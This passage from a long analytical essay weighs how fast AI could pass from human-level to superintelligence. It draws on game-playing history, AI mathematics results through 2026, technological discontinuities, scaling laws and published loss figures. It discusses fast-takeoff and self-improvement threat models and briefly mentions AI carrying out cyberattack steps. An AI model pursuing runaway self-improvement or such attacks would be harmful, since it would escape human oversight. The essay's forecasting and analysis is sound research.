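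Another possibility was that most people use their brains very inefficiently when they play chess. He imagined a child with a powerful gaming computer locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations a second. A weak chess player might be in the same position, while a strong player might be able to apply more of the brain to the game. Driving seemed to count against this, because brains are good at steering around moving objects, yet in 2017 driverless cars looked to him stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

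Or perhaps computers are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average falls within the human range. Alexander found it odd that this happens so often. One of his readers gave the good answer that people only hold human-versus-computer contests when both sides have a chance, so there are none for tasks like compiling spreadsheets. The list of crossing times therefore leaves out tasks, such as arithmetic, at which computers beat everyone almost from the start, which makes slow crossings look more typical than they are.

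Alexander thought the best explanation was that the range of human ability really is wide. If so, steady progress would take a long time to cross it in areas like scientific planning and political skill. But evolution produced that range very quickly, which suggests that a mind is easy to scale up once it passes some critical point. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admitted that existing AI hadn't behaved this way, since making a better chess program took a lot of work.

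### Bigger machines and new designs

Chess is the closest example of progress through simple scaling. For decades, chess programs searched ahead through possible moves and scored the positions they reached, so a faster computer could search further. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* moves ahead means examining roughly 35 to the power *d* positions. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further, or about four with the standard method of skipping hopeless lines. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced steady growth in playing strength.

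Even so, in one amateur experiment covering a recent period, better programming accounted for at least half of the improvement in chess performance. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between older and newer versions of the program Stockfish at different thinking times. Extra computing power accounted for 189 Elo points out of a total gain of 379 or 631, depending on the comparison, which is 30 to 50% of the improvement.

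Go needed a new design because a position offers far too many moves for the chess method. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to recognise promising moves and good positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) quoted an expert who called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. Later versions were stronger and used less hardware. Alexander's readers pointed out that an early version had used about 1,200 ordinary processors and 170 GPUs, while the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine. In October 2017 Google DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself and beat the Ke Jie version in 89 games out of 100.

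That last version, AlphaGo Zero, is probably the best historical example for people who expect a fast takeoff. It started from random play and, after three days of training, passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Researchers had taken decades to find a design that could cross the whole human range in less than a week. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of practice games and learn from every result, which it can't do when learning to run a company.

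The gain from size alone looks much smaller. A participant in an online debate about takeoff guessed that doubling the size of a network of this kind is worth about one handicap stone, and that people who have trained hard at Go span about ten stones. By that estimate, crossing the range would take ten doublings, or a network about 1,000 times bigger. If training data grew in proportion, training would take about a million times as much compute.

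A new design doesn't always produce a leap, either. DeepMind later applied the same approach to chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, seems to have had a rating just under 3,500 in 2017, and the best conventional program reached 3,529 by 2019. The new design was a huge advance in Go, where the old methods were poor, but only a small one in chess, where they were already excellent. Even the leap in Go was less surprising than it seemed. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early.

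### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 leading chatbots often got the product of two four-digit numbers wrong unless they had a calculator. The Lean FRO, which develops a widely used proof checker, records that in 2024 a Google DeepMind system performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Progress was still patchy in 2025, when one person who worked a lot with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 model gave a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when asked for anything non-trivial. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. In July 2026 AFP reported, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores.

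By then AI had moved on from school contests to problems no human had solved. Williams (2026) describes the sequence of results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems with million-dollar prizes. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

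Experts had not expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

AI went from an olympiad silver medal to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 28 months, while chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion. In Alexander's hard-takeoff example, AI proved the hypothesis within a month of reaching cow level, but the actual proof followed several years of visible progress.

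This progress came from changes in training as well as from larger models. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering. They gave models many problems with checkable answers and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct ones, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned than to simple scaling. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because computers can check proofs. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

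According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still checking. If his proof holds up, a human proved the hypothesis at about the same time. The AI-assisted proof would then put AI working with a mathematician level with the best mathematicians, which is remarkable but well short of superintelligence.

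The skill may also be narrow. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Yudkowsky, who takes a much darker view, called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Both could be right, because a system with very uneven abilities could still be dangerous in the fields where it is strong.

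In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that Yudkowsky's chart, which showed a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". Some people on the forum LessWrong wondered what he was conceding, since his original essay can also be read as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein. He clarified in a comment that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

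He still put that gap at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and thought that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. AI went from there to the Riemann hypothesis in two and a half years at most, so in mathematics it crossed the gap in about half the time of Alexander's moderate scenario. That was still far slower than Yudkowsky's older prediction that a fast takeoff would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

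Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, argued that the slow climb might be specific to language models. They quickly reach a roughly human level by imitating human text, but each further step requires someone to find better data or methods. A system that learned without imitation might cross the human range without slowing down. Greenblatt replied that performance had kept rising steadily with compute, and that METR's time horizons showed no slowdown once models reached human-like ability.

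### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI might also behave like other technologies. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on AI Impacts' search for cases in which a technology suddenly advanced well beyond its past trend. For each measure, such as the height of the tallest building, the researchers collected the successive records. At each new record, they extended the earlier trend, as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They counted a lead of ten years or more as a discontinuity, and a lead of more than a hundred as a large one. Grace called a jump robust if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

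Nuclear weapons illustrate the calculation. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another eleven doublings. At the old rate, those would have taken about 5,600 years. Grace (2015) had estimated that the leap was equal to about 6,000 years of progress.

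Across 38 trends, the researchers found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Five more caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years' worth of progress, and another 48 caused jumps in trends too noisy or sparse to be sure. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. This share is an upper limit for technology in general, since people had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress.

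Many of the jumps happened in measures that nobody had been trying hard to improve. Features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. In the First World War, the Germans built a gun that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air; the previous record was about one mile. They wanted to frighten Parisians, and nobody before them had much reason to shoot that high.

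In other cases a technology that had been improving gradually crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they set no records for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough to reach the other side. When two pilots crossed it in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this. AI could produce a similar surprise if it improved steadily at every part of a job but was useless for the whole job until it could do the last part.

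Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are the hardest case to explain away. Physicists had been looking for ones that work at higher temperatures since 1911, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90. This sudden jump came even though many capable people had already been trying to raise the temperature limit.

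The two AI trends in the study had no jumps of this kind. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in its contest, when every earlier entrant had mislabelled at least 25%, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this was less than ten years ahead of the trend. That finding is weak evidence because there were only two years of earlier contests for comparison. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. If the same holds for AI, a sudden jump should make people expect further fast progress.

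### The Christiano and Yudkowsky debate

Christiano thinks that AI will have few surprises of this kind, because a slightly worse version of anything valuable usually comes first. He expects that before someone builds an AI that can transform the economy in a year, someone else will have built one that can transform it in several years, and investors will have put a lot of money into it. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

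Yudkowsky's main counterexamples are the chimp brain and the nuclear bomb. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases particles that split, on average, *k* more atoms, so after 1,000 rounds the reaction's size is multiplied by *k* to the power 1,000. If *k* is 0.99, almost nothing is left, but if *k* is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times as large. A bomb just short of the threshold therefore doesn't explode. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence could have thresholds like this, most obviously at the point where AI can keep improving itself.

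The physics may not account for everything. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person argues that learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was also part of the progress, while another disagrees and calls it a mistake to force patterns onto the history of technology. Grace found that the first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect, though her cost estimates are very uncertain. Her finding supports Christiano if the measure is destruction per dollar, but the lack of a clear drop in cost would not have helped a government that was unprepared for a single aircraft to destroy a city.

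When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, they had trouble finding a near-term event they disagreed about. They settled on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI did win gold in time, but because Yudkowsky's probability was only about twice Christiano's, the result should shift an onlooker's odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about two.

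Christiano thinks AI's revenue is evidence for a gradual takeoff. In 2023 he reasoned that if takeoff were going to be sudden, AI's annual revenue beforehand could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue had already passed through two of those steps, reaching about $1 billion, without a sudden takeoff. That eliminated a third of the chances for a sudden takeoff, which raised the odds of a gradual one relative to it by half. Byrnes replied that his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money today's AI will earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive element decays. Christiano answered that it does imply that such systems won't transform the world first.

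I find Christiano's answer convincing, but AI's progress in mathematics raises a difficulty for it. AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet world output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. If AI this capable is close to superintelligence, the economic warning he predicted is late, but if superintelligence is still a long way off, his prediction hasn't been tested yet.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like design

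Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that AI will be an exception, because brains use a powerful learning method that nobody has found yet. The human cortex has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning method. He expects someone to work out that method before language models reach superintelligence.

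Byrnes thinks such an AI would need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming GPU, and a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. For the largest models of that year, a thousandth is about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. A commenter on his essay estimated that a brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, more than a hundred times as many. For Byrnes to be right, the brain must do much less useful arithmetic than that, or do it wastefully.

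Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work between the first version that seems relevant and superintelligence. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which matches his upper limit for the calendar time. At the lower limit, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps in the same week. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had written. A brain-like AI would have to learn almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did, and Byrnes thinks that anything that can reach human level that way would keep improving with little extra work.

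Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He expects that to happen too, but he thinks that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to matter, it will already be good at everything else. More neurons, faster thinking, more curiosity and the ability to make copies would all be available at once. He doubts that anyone could delay the process by more than months, and tens of thousands of people or groups would have enough hardware to attempt it themselves.

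Greenblatt replied that the new design, like everything else, would have a worse version first. Researchers would get part of it working before they had all of it, and they could combine that part with language models, so its early gains would show up as part of existing progress. They would also probably get it working on a very large cluster long before they could make it efficient enough for a gaming GPU. He therefore expects AI to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on cheap hardware.

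Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He says that if takeoff is going to be gradual, something must hold the new AI back for years after it starts to look impressive, and he can't think what that would be. The challenge is fair, but the obstacle might be a long list of smaller problems that nobody can name in advance. Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which researchers could use whenever they got stuck.

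Go is the closest precedent, and it partly supports both Byrnes and Greenblatt. AlphaGo Zero arrived roughly two years after a program first beat a professional, which is Byrnes's upper limit. But weaker versions came first, as Greenblatt would expect, and DeepMind played them in public matches. The chess result suggests that much depends on how good language models are by the time a rival design works. Byrnes thought their reliance on human text would keep them near the limits of existing human knowledge. This year's new mathematics makes that much harder to believe, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. Better language models would leave less for a new design to add when it first appeared, but they would also give its inventors more help in improving it.

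## Scaling experiments with the design held fixed

The records in games and mathematics reflect both bigger machines and better methods, so they can't isolate the effect of size. Scaling experiments come much closer, because researchers build the same model at many sizes, change as little else as they can, and measure how performance varies.

### How a scaling experiment works

Most of these experiments concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a score called the loss. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came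 next, and average the result over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

The researchers measure each model's loss on text they kept out of its training, and then fit a curve through the results. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted this scaling law:

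*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

- *L* is the loss on unseen text.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The estimate was 1.69.
- *A* and *B* are constants, about 406 and 411, that set how much a limited size and limited data cost.
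- α and β, about 0.34 and 0.28, set how quickly those costs shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

Chinchilla, the model the team built from these results, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Scaling can reduce only the last two terms, which total about 0.25.

If a developer has ten times the training compute and splits the increase equally between parameters and data, each grows by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten. The parameter term falls by 32% and the data term by 28%, so the reducible part of the loss falls by about 30%. The total loss falls by less than 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. Halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute.

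Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*. They recovered the data from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted it poorly. The original error margins were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500. With the corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. The correction also lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. So researchers know fairly well how quickly scaling reduces the loss, but not how much reducible loss remains.

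An even bigger correction concerned how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, had advised developers with ten times the compute to make a model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow about equally, which meant that a mistake in method had held back even experiments designed to isolate scale. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model four times its size and did better on nearly every test.

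When the method is held fixed, though, predictions have been very good. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Patel (2023) cites OpenAI's report that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Why a steady fall in loss can hide a jump in ability

Loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token, which is not what people use models for. In Patel's essay, written as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the sceptic points out that models already predict the next token better than people do. Passing people on this measure did not produce human-level AI, so we can't use loss to predict when a model will pass them at anything else.

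Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a large change in what a model can do might barely change its loss. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof works. If a bigger model raises the probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only about 0.002. The tenfold increase in Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 0.07, more than thirty times as much.

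In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every multi-digit addition wrong, and making them several times larger hardly helped, but at 13 billion parameters the score rose sharply. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores.

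Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. A sum usually earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p* to the power ten. As *p* rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked gradual.

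This reply explains the graphs well, but the jumps could still do harm. An AI that can carry out 99% of the steps in a cyberattack may fail every time until it learns the rest. The reply does offer a better warning, because someone who knows in advance which steps matter can track a model's reliability at each one and see it rising while the score for the whole task is still close to zero.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws a much stronger conclusion from smooth scaling laws. He argues that they have held with no sudden change as compute grew more than a millionfold, and that this undermines the idea of a critical threshold. But loss can improve smoothly even if ability has a threshold, as the ten-token answers show. His main graph is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its line for "observed" progress was calculated from the growth of training compute using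 the scaling law. The line would have been smooth whatever the models could do.

### Logarithmic returns

A common summary is that ability grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. Each addition takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and whether such returns are disappointing depends on how much each addition is worth.

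Andy Jones tested this with the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes and had them play one another. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, as the logarithmic rule predicts, until the programs approached perfect play and could improve no further. Within that range, a program should win about 18 of every 19 games against one trained with a tenth of the compute.

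The evidence for language models is less clear, because the best models approach the maximum score on the tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32%, GPT-3 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-4.1 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. El Louadi cites shrinking annual gains on MMLU, from 16 points in 2021 to under 4 in 2025, as evidence of diminishing returns to research spending. But by then the best models had almost no points left to gain, so the slowdown reflects the exam's upper limit rather than the returns to research.

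Harder tests only postpone the problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no measure of general ability has evenly spaced units. Going from a 50% to a 73% chance of outscoring someone in a maths exam, and then to 88%, doesn't add one unit of mathematical ability each time. IQ points aren't evenly spaced either. If the units are uneven, the claim that ability grows with the logarithm of compute partly reflects how someone chose to draw the vertical axis. This objection doesn't apply to Hex, because the score is what the players care about.

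### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Developers now scale reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, as well as pretraining. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers helped models improve quickly at mathematics. Longer reasoning requires more compute every time someone uses the model.

OpenAI demonstrated both in 2024 with its model o1, whose accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of either kind of compute. On a difficult American maths exam, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer. With 1,000 attempts and a separately trained scorer to choose among them, it reached 93%. Going from 74% to 93% therefore took a thousand times as many attempts, although the last problems are also the hardest.

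Pretraining contributed little to the first part of this gain. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which followed o1. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on an index that combines many tests. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study whether reinforcement learning has its own scaling law. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then flattening towards a ceiling. Some choices of method only affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. The early part of a run predicted the rest well, even for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. So reinforcement learning can be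 as predictable as pretraining, but with a given method and set of problems it seems to stop helping sooner.

Reinforcement learning has also helped unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked four measures of progress and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. If so, the method produces specialized ability more readily than general intelligence.

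Some of the boost may be temporary. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can scale it up a hundredfold and only double total compute. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies total compute by more than five. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues on these grounds that the recent acceleration might move the long-term trend forward by less than a year and then stop. The evidence so far doesn't fit that very well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and neither has gone back to its old pace.

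Extra thinking time matters for takeoff because it needs no new training run. A company with enough chips can apply a hundred times the thinking to a problem the same day. Jones found that a Hex program with ten times the training could play as well using about a fifteenth of the computation per game, so developers can to some extent trade training for thinking time. The trade works best when somebody can check the answer. A thousand attempts at a proof are useful if a proof checker can pick out one that works, but a thousand business plans are usually less useful because there is no comparable way to pick out the best.

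### Limits of data, and the share due to better methods

Simple scaling needs more data as well as more compute. Under Hoffmann's recipe, data grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text. Patel's sceptic argued in 2023 that developers were short of data by a factor of 100,000, based on an estimate that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ operations. The believer answered that models would learn from material they had generated and checked themselves. The sceptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add abilities rather than bring out ones a model already had. This year's results in mathematics make that reply very hard to defend, at least where a computer can check the work.

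Patel has since tried to measure where pretraining progress came from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public model designs and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better designs as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer in 2025 could combine them to match a small 2019 model with about 1/44 of the compute.

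Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which is tiny by current standards, and they doubt that the split carries over to large models. Small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, while large ones can absorb a lot of low-quality text. They also think better designs mainly made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that happen only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. There is no single answer to how much of that fourfold gain came from scale and how much from the method.

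Companies' own figures suggest that methods have mattered a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most about forty times as many as the largest published models of 2022. On Hoffmann's exponents, forty times the compute removes only about 43% of the reducible loss. Over the same period, language models went from getting four-digit multiplication wrong to helping solve Millennium problems. Anthropic's strongest unreleased models may have used more compute, and the company also uses a lot of it for experiments and generating data, but this progress is still hard to describe as the same design made bigger.

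Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, ability still rose at about half the rate seen at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% of that rate. Roughly half of recent progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. The other half was not all due to scale, because better data and better designs also improve text prediction. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of how fast methods improve efficiency differ by a factor of ten, so any precise split is doubtful.

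### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests that loss itself could be the unit of ability if nobody can agree on another. He argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict a huge body of text. He proposes that companies compare models, and perhaps agree on limits, using perplexity, which is the number *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of two means that the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

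Pachocki published losses for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code the company had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance a model gave to the right token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5 to 47% at the 0.76 model. That ten-point rise spans most of the difference between the first ChatGPT and a system that solves Millennium problems. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but the loss can't be used to tell which ones. Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

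Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures from his charts. The index in the last column combines many tests and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

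| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

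GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order. Kaplan also worries that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse than it is without making the finished product less capable, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining.

The Claude losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because the companies measured different text. Even on the same text, loss per token depends on how the software splits the text into tokens. A passage with a total loss of 225 averages 0.9 per token if it is split into 250 tokens, and 1.125 if it is split into 200 longer ones. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the published numbers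 don't correct for this. If they don't, they understate the improvement between those two models.

A more basic problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows *E*, the part of the loss that no model could remove, for this collection of code. The loss fell by 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If *E* is 0.5, OpenAI removed 35% of the reducible loss, which on Hoffmann's exponents corresponds to about 17 times the effective compute. If *E* is 0.7, it removed 70%, which corresponds to more than 2,000 times.

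OpenAI's curve is also puzzling because it steepens in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026). This doesn't break the scaling law, which relates loss to parameters and data, not to dates. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and the company admits that it used little held-out text.

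gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary explanation, without insisting that it is right. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved quickly to larger runs on computers it already had. If gw is right, this was a small hardware overhang. Grace had asked why developers would leave so much computing power unused, and here the answer would be that they had tried to use it and failed.

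This burst of pretraining progress did not produce an equally sharp jump in overall ability. General capability indexes didn't speed up by anything close to a factor of seven. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a model's gains in prediction can differ from its gains on long tasks.

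### Whether one more step could be enough

Once an AI reaches expert level, its developer could train the same design with ten times the compute. The closest public test of this step is GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-4o and came before OpenAI had combined a model of that size with heavy reinforcement learning. It gained 10 points on Anthropic's index. Reinforcement learning had given o3 more than twice that gain with little or no extra pretraining, and Anthropic's best model gained 16 points from all causes between June and November 2026. This evidence suggests that one step of pure scaling improves a model about as much as a few months of ordinary progress.

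The comparison is rough, because the two models differed in more than size and the index's units may not be equal. The Hex result is a reason not to dismiss a single tenfold step. Where systems compete directly, as in trading or hacking, a modest and steady improvement could let one of two evenly matched systems win almost every time. Something similar could happen with hard problems whose answers can be checked, and a field that seemed just out of reach one month could be solved the next. If a tenfold step multiplied a model's odds of solving a problem by ten, its chance of success at each attempt might go from 1% to 9%. Over fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 40% to 99%.

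Superintelligence, though, also has to cover fields with no opponent to beat and no quick way to check an answer. One more tenfold increase in scale seems unlikely to be enough for an expert-level system to do that. Three or four might be, and the ratio between dogs and humans suggests about three. The speed of the transition would then depend mainly on how long each increase takes. If developers can achieve one only by adding new chips and power stations, it will take far longer than a training run.

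## How fast chips and power can be added

Developers have increased the training compute of the largest language models about fivefold every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It has doubled every 5.2 months, slightly faster than the six months typical of the 2010s. This rate gives a first estimate of how long a developer would have to wait for enough compute if superintelligence takes ten times, or nine hundred times, as much as human-level AI.

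### Turning compute ratios into years

If compute grows by the same factor every year, then

years needed = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

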